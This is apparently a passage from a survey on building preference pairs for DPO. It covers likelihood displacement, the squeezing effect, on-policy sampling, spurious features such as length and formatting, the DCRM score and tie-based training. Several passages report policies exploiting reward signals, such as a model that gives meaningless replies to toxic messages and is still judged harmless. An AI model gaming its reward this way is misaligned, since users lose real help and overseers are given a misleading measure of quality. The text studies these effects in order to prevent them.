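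DPO-Positive, a loss from Pal and colleagues, keeps DPO's comparison and adds a term that helps keep the probability of the chosen response high. In the opening example, DPO treats ending at −50 and −70 as equal to ending at −65 and −85, but the added term gives the first outcome a lower loss. BoNBoN's fine-tuning term and the extra term in Open Character Training have the same purpose.

On ordinary data, edit distance was a poor predictor of whether training would make the chosen response less likely. When Razin and colleagues grouped UltraFeedback pairs by edit distance instead of CHES, the chosen responses became more likely in nearly every group. Training on deliberately edited pairs could still make the chosen response less likely. Different models wrote UltraFeedback's responses separately, so even its most similar pairs may be unlike a response and its revision.

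### The squeezing effect

Lowering the probability of the rejected response can also cause displacement by itself, if the policy was already unlikely to produce that response. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. To lower one token's probability, gradient descent lowers that token's score and raises the scores of all other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, so the tokens that are already likely gain the most.

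The next table applies one large step, with a step size of 1, to an invented distribution over four tokens:

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80.3% | 59.5% |
| B | 20% | 13.9% | 28.0% |
| C | 9% | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Pushing down D frees less than one percentage point of probability, but A gains ten because B and C also lose probability. If B was the start of a good answer, that answer becomes less likely even though only D was rejected. Pushing down A, the most likely token, raises the probability of all the others.

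An upward push on a chosen token in the same context cancels this effect, as Razin and colleagues pointed out and Ren acknowledges in the thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025). Ren argues that the cancellation is complete only while the two responses share the same context. As they diverge, the upward push offsets less of the downward push on later rejected tokens, so squeezing can build up over the length of the response. Upward pushes are also spread over many good answers, while downward pushes keep moving probability to the same tokens the model already favours. In a small experiment with 16 tokens and random sequences, the distribution still became more concentrated after equal numbers of upward and downward pushes.

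The squeezing analysis holds the hidden embeddings fixed, so it can't explain the "No" over "Never" result, where both tokens follow the same context. The two explanations are best seen as describing separate causes of the same effect.

To look for squeezing in real models, Ren and Sutherland trained small Pythia and Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 pairs and tracked the probability of many kinds of responses, including paraphrases and unrelated sentences. During DPO, every kind they tracked became less likely. At each position in the chosen response, they also took the model's most likely next token given the response up to that point. The log probability of the sequence formed by these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. This sequence needn't be a good answer or even fluent. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability explains why models sometimes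 repeat phrases after long DPO training.

The danger is greatest when the rejected responses are off-policy, since the policy may assign very low probability to text from another model. It also grows during training, as DPO lowers the probability of the rejected responses further. DPO's weight $w$ gives little protection at first, because it depends on how much the probability has changed from the reference model, not on the probability itself. Even a rejected response that the policy would almost never produce starts with a weight of 0.5.

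Ren and Sutherland fine-tune on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer improbable when DPO begins. With ChatGPT as the judge, the resulting policy beat one trained the usual way in 47% of comparisons before DPO and 69% after four passes. With Claude as the judge, the win rate rose from 47% to 60%. According to the thesis, this method is risky when rejected responses contain harmful material, because DPO may not fully undo the fine-tuning.

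Later work has mostly supported the diagnosis and looked for less demanding remedies. *MaPPO* weakens the downward push on the rejected response. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to rejected-response gradients that grow fastest along directions where the loss is sharply curved, and uses an optimiser that avoids them. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, finds that squeezing arises with "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates well from the chosen ones. Their loss is small, but the remaining push on them is disproportionately large and noisy.

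### When on-policy responses help

Tajwar and colleagues tested on-policy sampling in tasks where they controlled what counted as a good response, and found it most useful when the policy had to move far from the reference model. Algorithms did better if they sampled new responses more often when the reward favoured very short responses, which the reference model rarely wrote, but this made little difference when the reward favoured responses of average length. Similarly, DPO on new pairs, sampled from the current policy and ranked with a reward model, beat DPO on a fixed dataset in the first task and did about equally well in the second.

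Pan and colleagues studied a different mixture in 2025, adding on-policy rejected responses to off-policy data from UltraFeedback. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Average score of chosen responses | No on-policy data | 10% on-policy | 20% on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.93 | 34.5% | 39.4% | 39.2% |
| −4.18 | 25.8% | 27.7% | 27.4% |

A small share of on-policy data helped, and it helped more when the chosen responses were good. The 34.5% baseline has the same scores as the pairing of the best response with the second worst. The strongest off-policy pairing, best with worst, reached 36.5%, so the gain over that pairing is about three points. School mathematics scores also improved slightly with the better chosen responses, but TruthfulQA scores fell by about two points.

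These results qualify Pan and colleagues' claim that the rejected response matters little. Its source seems to matter at least as much as its quality. The squeezing effect would predict this, but the probabilities were not measured.

They stopped at 20% on-policy data because of reports that too much makes training unstable. That isn't a general limit, since LLM-jp-4's developers and Xiao and colleagues trained successfully with every response sampled from the starting policy.

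Pan and colleagues also prove that DPO becomes nearly the same as supervised fine-tuning when the chosen responses stay fixed and the rejected ones are random samples from the current policy. For small $\beta$, the gradient is approximately

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_w}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]\Big)$$

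The first term is the fine-tuning loss on the chosen responses. The rejected responses are random samples from the policy. A policy's probabilities always sum to one, so the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over its own samples is zero. Training against the rejected responses therefore has no effect on average, apart from a small correction that produces the KL term.

This result assumes that the weight $w$ is close to 0.5 and that rejected responses are random. The first assumption holds early in training but not once the reward gaps are large. The second fails when a judge picks the worst of several samples, because the rejected responses then have particular faults, and the effects of lowering their probabilities don't cancel out.

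Some evidence also suggests that training on rejected responses has benefits that fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone can't provide. Tajwar and colleagues found that DPO beat this kind of fine-tuning on both AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates two effects in DPO, raising the probability of chosen responses and lowering the probability of rejected ones. On familiar kinds of prompts, raising the probability of chosen responses contributed most. On unfamiliar ones, lowering the probability of rejected responses at first moved the policy the wrong way but contributed later in training, which may help explain why DPO generalises better than fine-tuning.

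### Choosing pairs with these effects in mind

On-policy sampling reduces squeezing, but it doesn't prevent displacement between similar responses. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, refusal rates fell sharply even though the model being trained had generated both responses in every pair. A developer who uses DPO therefore has to check both how similar the two responses are and how likely the policy was to write the rejected one.

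When the chosen response is a light edit of the rejected one, the main concern is that the two are so similar that DPO may lower the probability of both. CLAIR's pairs carry this risk because the chosen response is a revision that shares much of the rejected response's text. Squeezing should be mild, since the policy itself writes the rejected response. The concern about similarity fits the finding that CLAIR's pairs helped far more with APO-zero than with DPO. Edited pairs are therefore a good reason to use a loss that directly counters a drop in the chosen response's probability, such as APO-zero or DPO-Positive.

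Opposed prompts usually produce two clearly different responses, but DPO computes their probabilities under the plain prompt, where a reply written to be harmful or unhelpful may be very unlikely. RLCD avoided this problem by training a reward model, while DLMA uses DPO and is therefore exposed to squeezing. A developer can compute each rejected response's probability under the plain prompt and drop the least likely ones, much as West-of-N's likelihood filter does for reward models. The developer can also use an ordinary response from the policy as the rejected one and add an extra prompt only when generating the chosen one. Ren and Sutherland's remedy is a poor choice here because it would fine-tune the policy on the harmful replies.

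Best and worst responses from a small on-policy pool are the safest of the three, provided the responses in the pool differ meaningfully. If the policy answers a prompt the same way every time, the best and worst may be two versions of the same refusal. A minimum reward margin removes some of these pairs. CHES is a useful second check because a reward model can give different scores to responses that the policy represents almost identically.

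Pace and colleagues found that the lowest-scoring response in a large pool is more likely to be something the policy rarely writes. Squeezing could therefore help explain why policies got worse when Xiao and colleagues used the lowest-scoring of 400 responses as the rejected one. They could test this by comparing the probabilities of the lowest-scoring responses with those of responses scoring near $\mu - 2\sigma$, and by tracking the chosen response's probability during training.

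## Unintended differences between chosen and rejected responses

Pairing clearly different responses lowers the risk that DPO makes the chosen one less likely, but it also gives the policy more differences to learn. Neither the DPO loss nor the reward-model loss specifies which difference the developer cares about. If the chosen responses are usually both more accurate and longer, rewarding either quality lowers the loss.

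*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a model can learn unintended differences in DPO. It splits the features of a response into core features, which determine its quality, and spurious ones, which don't. A spurious feature may be more common among the chosen responses, so that it predicts the label directly. It may also vary together with a core feature, as when longer answers tend to be more complete, and then training partly rewards the spurious feature too. Both effects come from the distribution of pairs, so collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't remove them. How a developer makes the pairs largely determines which spurious features they contain.

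### Opposed prompts

Training on RLCD's pairs rewards a response for the log odds that it came from the positive prompt, so any phrase that the positive prompt makes more common earns a reward. Yang and colleagues therefore had to cut many mentions of politeness from their harmlessness prompts. The policy had learned to open replies with a stock "Thank you" or "Sorry", which they admit makes a reply slightly less harmful, but they wanted a fair comparison with RLAIF.

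The model trained with RLCD using prompts about harmlessness alone learned to give irrelevant replies for a similar reason. A meaningless reply to a toxic message is harmless, so when GPT-4 was asked only about harm, it still preferred this model to the untrained one in 80.8% of comparisons and to the one trained with RLAIF in 80.3%.

Length changed as well. The table gives average output lengths in tokens:

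| Policy | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LLaMA-7B | 67.5 | 79.1 | 159.4 |
| Context distillation, 7B data | 26.5 | 34.1 | 80.7 |
| RLCD, 7B data | 66.5 | 118.0 | 115.9 |
| RLCD, 30B data | 73.3 | 108.3 | 138.7 |
| RLAIF, 30B data | 78.1 | 84.7 | 88.6 |

On the helpfulness task, the model trained using RLCD with 7B data gave answers about 50% longer than the untrained model's. Yang and colleagues think longer answers are often more helpful. Asked what Thomas Edison invented, the context distillation model answered "The light bulb", while the RLCD model wrote a full paragraph that was more informative but wrongly credited Edison with the video camera. On the outlining task, the untrained model's outputs are long mainly because bad formatting kept them running to the 300-token limit.

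If GPT-4 favours long answers, the extra length of RLCD's responses would inflate its win rates. But length can't explain all of GPT-4's verdicts. With 30B data, GPT-4 preferred RLAIF's outlines 64% of the time, even though RLCD's were 50 tokens longer.

Yang and colleagues measured variety by cutting each response to its first 20 words and calculating the share of distinct words in a 10,000-word sample per method. On harmlessness with 7B data, the share was 11.0% for RLCD, 25.9% for RLAIF and 22.9% for the untrained model. They attribute RLCD's low share to repetitive refusals, and the measure is especially sensitive to stock openings because it counts only the first 20 words. RLCD's training pairs were as varied as RLAIF's (21.5% against 21.3%), so the repetition must have arisen later, probably when PPO shifted probability towards the replies that the reward model scored highest. With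 30B data the drop nearly disappeared (21.3% against 22.1%), and there was no comparable drop on the other two tasks.

### Pairs from different models

When one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, the policy can lower the loss by learning to imitate the first model's style. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, found this in two pilot experiments. In the first, they trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat with DPO to prefer responses from Gemma-2-9B-IT over those from the weaker Mistral-7B-Instruct. LLaMA's raw win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 10.4% to 9.0%. Of the ten tokens whose frequency rose most, five belonged to emojis, and most of the others marked bold text or bullet points. These kinds of tokens were much more common in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones.

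In the second experiment, people had written the chosen solutions to school mathematics problems, and the model had generated the rejected ones. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 23.9% to 18.2%. The trained model used more digits, as the human solutions did, but often in repetitive and nonsensical calculations.

Curci and colleagues pointed out in 2026 that an average over the whole dataset can hide how well a feature like this predicts the label. Suppose the chosen model uses headings in 70% of its mathematics answers and 30% of its chat answers, and the rejected model does the reverse. With equal numbers of each kind of prompt, both models use headings half the time, so headings appear not to predict the label. Within mathematics or within chat, however, a rule based on headings identifies the chosen response 70% of the time, and the policy can infer from the prompt which rule applies.

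Weak features are also more predictive in combination. Suppose one model writes the chosen responses and another writes the rejected ones, and ten unrelated features each appear in 60% of the first model's responses and 40% of the second's. A guess based on one feature would pick the chosen response 60% of the time, but a guess based on how many of the ten features each response has would be right about 81% of the time. Removing one feature from the data would therefore lower this accuracy only slightly.

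*More is Less*, the safety study that favoured training a model on its own responses, compared several ways of building the pairs. It fine-tuned six open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters for general use and safety, then ran DPO on each dataset of pairs. In three datasets, the rejected responses came from the model being trained. Each used a different source for the chosen responses: the human-preferred responses in the original dataset, GPT-4o, or a larger open model. In two other datasets, a reward model picked the best and worst responses from a pool written by six or eleven models. In another, it picked both from the trained model's own responses. GPT-4o then judged the trained models' answers to 100 harmful requests.

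Training on the three datasets with labels fixed by source produced the least safe models. Averaged over the six models, between 54% and 57% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 22% to 28% for the mixed pools and 14% for the model's own responses. Scores on general benchmarks barely differed between the datasets, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem.

*More is Less* trained a linear classifier to distinguish chosen from rejected responses, to see how easily the policy could tell them apart. When GPT-4o had written the chosen responses, the classifier separated the two almost perfectly, and the DPO loss fell close to zero within the first few steps. When the model had written both, the classifier's scores overlapped much more and the loss fell slowly. Across all the models and datasets, attacks succeeded least often when separability was moderate. The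 paper suggests that the policy learns superficial cues from pairs that are very easy to separate, and that pairs that are very hard to separate contain too little information about safety.

This evidence is only a correlation, and attempts to find the cue failed. For the pairs with human-preferred responses, the attack success rate was 51%. It was 49% after matching the average lengths of the chosen and rejected responses, 60% after removing stray formatting, and 53% after matching relevance scores. With 100 test requests, each figure has a standard error of about five percentage points, so any of these changes could be due to chance. The policy may have combined many small cues.

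*More is Less* doesn't test a simpler explanation. Labelling by source rejects everything the model wrote, including any safe refusals it had learned from the earlier fine-tuning, so DPO would train the model away from those refusals.

The choice of safety measure also matters. On a second measure, based on keywords, the eleven-model pool did better than the model's own responses, with average attack success rates of 36% and 54% respectively. GPT-4o's verdict is probably the better guide, because a model can give a harmless answer without using a stock refusal phrase, but the two measures give very different results.

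The advantage of using a single model seems to contradict Curci and colleagues, who got better results by adding more generators. Both findings make sense if the damage depends on how well the model that wrote a response predicts whether it was chosen or rejected. It predicts this perfectly when one model always writes the chosen response and another the rejected one, partly when a judge picks from a pool of models' responses, and not at all when one model writes everything.

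### Best and worst of a pool

When all the responses come from one model, training can't use their source to distinguish chosen from rejected ones, but the judge's own preferences still create differences between them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer responses are over-represented among the chosen ones in preference datasets, and that RLHF greatly amplifies even a slight imbalance. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* reports similar imbalances in other response features in the training data for reward models. A reward model can therefore learn a preference for length or formatting from human labels and pass it to the policy through the pairs it selects.

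Recent reward models still tend to score longer responses higher. On RewardBench 2, *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that score and length have a rank correlation of 0.37 for a Llama-based reward model from AllenAI and 0.27 for one from Skywork. Some of this correlation may be justified, since longer answers can be better.

Pairing the best and worst responses from a pool magnifies a weak correlation between length and score. Suppose that among the responses to one prompt, length and score are both normally distributed with a correlation of 0.27. If the judge compares two random responses, the one it scores higher is the longer one about 59% of the time. The best of five responses is longer than the worst about 67% of the time, and with 64 responses this rises to about 82%. A larger pool makes the labels more accurate but also makes length a better predictor of them.

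DPO can then amplify the difference in length, as it did with the number of bold headings in Geng and colleagues' experiment.

### DCRM: reward margin per unit of difference

Huang and Goyal propose a single score for judging whether a pair contains enough of the wanted difference. The distance-calibrated reward margin, or DCRM, divides the reward margin by the total distance between the two responses:

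$$\mathrm{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the reward margin, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between the two responses' log probabilities under the reference model. The edit distance $e_\Delta$ is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other.

Take two candidate pairs for the same prompt. The first has a margin of 0.05, an edit distance of 450 and a log probability difference of 100. Its numerator is 0.0125 and its denominator 551, so its DCRM is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁵. The second has a margin of only 0.04, but its distances are 250 and 50, which gives 3.3 × 10⁻⁵. Best-versus-worst selection would take the first pair, while DCRM favours the second. (Margins this small are normal for ArmoRM, the reward model that Huang and Goyal used.)

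They compared three types of pair: both responses from one model with labels from the reward model, responses from two models with labels from the reward model, and responses from two models with the stronger one always chosen. The table shows the average DCRM, multiplied by 100,000, and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval after DPO:

| Pairs | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat: DCRM | Win rate | LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct: DCRM | Win rate |
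|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 12.6% | – | 14.2% |
| Both from the policy | 4.54 | 22.4% | 7.53 | 22.8% |
| Both from Gemma | 2.87 | 15.9% | 3.15 | 24.6% |
| Both from Mistral | 1.59 | 15.5% | 1.68 | 19.4% |
| One from each, reward model labels | 1.13 | 14.1% | 1.17 | 20.0% |
| One from each, Gemma always chosen | 0.43 | 13.3% | 0.44 | 10.3% or 17.8% |

(Huang and Goyal give two different figures for the last entry.)

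The last two rows use the same responses, so only the labels can explain the difference between them. The reward model chose Gemma's response about 70% of the time, which made the source a much weaker predictor of the label. But the fixed labels also contradicted the reward model on the other 30% of pairs, so label errors may explain part of the drop.

The table overstates the harm of mixing sources. For pairs from one model, Huang and Goyal took the best and worst of five responses, but for mixed pairs they took a single response from each model. When they searched larger pools for the mixed pair with the widest margin, the win rates rose to 16.2% and 21.7%, about as high as with pairs from Gemma or Mistral alone. The main danger seems to come from using the source to decide which response is labeled as chosen.

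Across the datasets, DCRM's correlation with improvement was 0.59 on AlpacaEval, 0.49 on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, and 0.20 on MT-Bench. The log probability difference alone had a correlation of −0.55 with improvement on AlpacaEval, so combining the three quantities adds little predictive power.

Huang and Goyal also had GPT-4o-mini name the three most prominent differences between each policy's answers before and after training. Improvements in a relevant feature, such as correctness or helpfulness, made up 30% of these differences when LLaMA-2 had trained on its own responses, but only 19% when the chosen response always came from Gemma.

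For choosing pairs from an existing pool, they propose best-of-$N^2$ pairing, which considers every combination of two responses and keeps the one with the highest DCRM. Compared with choosing the widest margin from the same pool, it changed the length-controlled win rates as follows:

| Pool | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own responses | 22.4% → 22.4% | 22.8% → 24.8% |
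| Mistral's responses | 15.5% → 17.4% | 19.4% → 21.7% |
| Gemma's and Mistral's responses | 16.2% → 16.8% | 21.7% → 24.5% |

The gains are small but fairly consistent, and they take little extra work because the method reuses responses and scores that the developer already has. The margin matters most. Without it, the method picks the two most similar responses, and LLaMA-2 reached only 14.8% on its own responses. Razin and colleagues' work on likelihood displacement would predict a poor result from such similar pairs, although Huang and Goyal didn't track the probabilities. Dropping the edit distance instead of the margin raised the length-controlled win rate to 24.0% but lowered the Arena-Hard score.

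DCRM has two weaknesses. Its numerator comes from a reward model, so if that model scores long answers higher, DCRM treats extra length as a desired difference. Both distances also tend to grow with the length of the responses, which favours short pairs. LLaMA-2's answers didn't become shorter after training on the selected pairs, but a developer should still check whether answers get shorter.

### Reducing the differences

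The easiest precaution is to make the two sides of a pair similar from the start. Opposed prompts can differ by only a few words, which takes almost no effort, though the separate effect of doing this has not been measured. When pairs are selected from a pool, the difference in length between the two responses can be limited, as LLM-jp-4's developers did. Minimal edits such as CLAIR's also remove many incidental differences, but they make the responses more similar, which increases the risk of displacement.

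Length controls can harm accuracy when length is relevant. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 study in which Bu and colleagues tested balancing lengths in the training data and giving the reward model separate outputs for length and quality. Both methods weakened the link between reward and length, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* also raises the concern that suppressing one feature may push the policy towards others that the reward model scores highly.

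Corrections to a trained reward model can fail on new data. *One Bias After Another* tested a correction meant to remove length bias. On RewardBench 2, it raised the AllenAI model's correlation with length from 0.37 to 0.44 and made no significant difference to the Skywork model's.

A developer can instead add pairs that vary the irrelevant feature on purpose. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* rewrites rejected responses to exaggerate a feature such as jargon, keeps the original chosen responses, and fine-tunes the reward model on these pairs together with ordinary preference data. This reduced the model's excess preference for all five features tested, most of all for jargon and vagueness. Training against several features at once also consistently improved results on length, jargon and vagueness without lowering quality. However, the response with the exaggerated feature is always the rejected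 one, so too many of these pairs could train the reward model to give low scores to long or technical answers even when the user needs one.

Ties avoid that problem by training the reward model to prefer neither response. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) takes two answers to one question, pairs both with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answer is relevant to the new question, so the reward model learns not to reward bullet points in an answer that doesn't address the question.

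Moya and colleagues use ties with DPO. They take a chosen response and change only its style, then train on the two versions with either one equally likely to be marked as better. If $m$ is the gap in implicit reward between the two versions, the average loss for the tie is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when $m = 0$. If the policy assigns one style 2 more points of reward than the other, the loss is 1.13, and training pushes the two rewards back together. A tie has no effect if the policy already assigns both styles the same reward.

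Because many ties have little effect, Moya and colleagues select a few. Their less compute-intensive rule ranks ties by the size of $m$, which requires only the policy's and the reference model's probabilities. In a simplified model, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to $m\tanh(m/2)$, so a tie with $m = 2$ has about 12 times the expected benefit of one with $m = 0.5$. They report that selected ties reduced reliance on spurious features about as much as a larger number of random ones, including in language models. The theory is less general because it assumes a log-linear policy, normally distributed style differences and small updates. Some individual ties can increase reliance on spurious features.

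Ties also require rewriting a response to change its style but not its quality, so the developer must know which feature to change. This works for length or bullet points, but not for the cues in *More is Less*, which are unidentified. For those, the practical remedy is to stop a response's source from predicting its label, ideally by sampling both responses from the policy.
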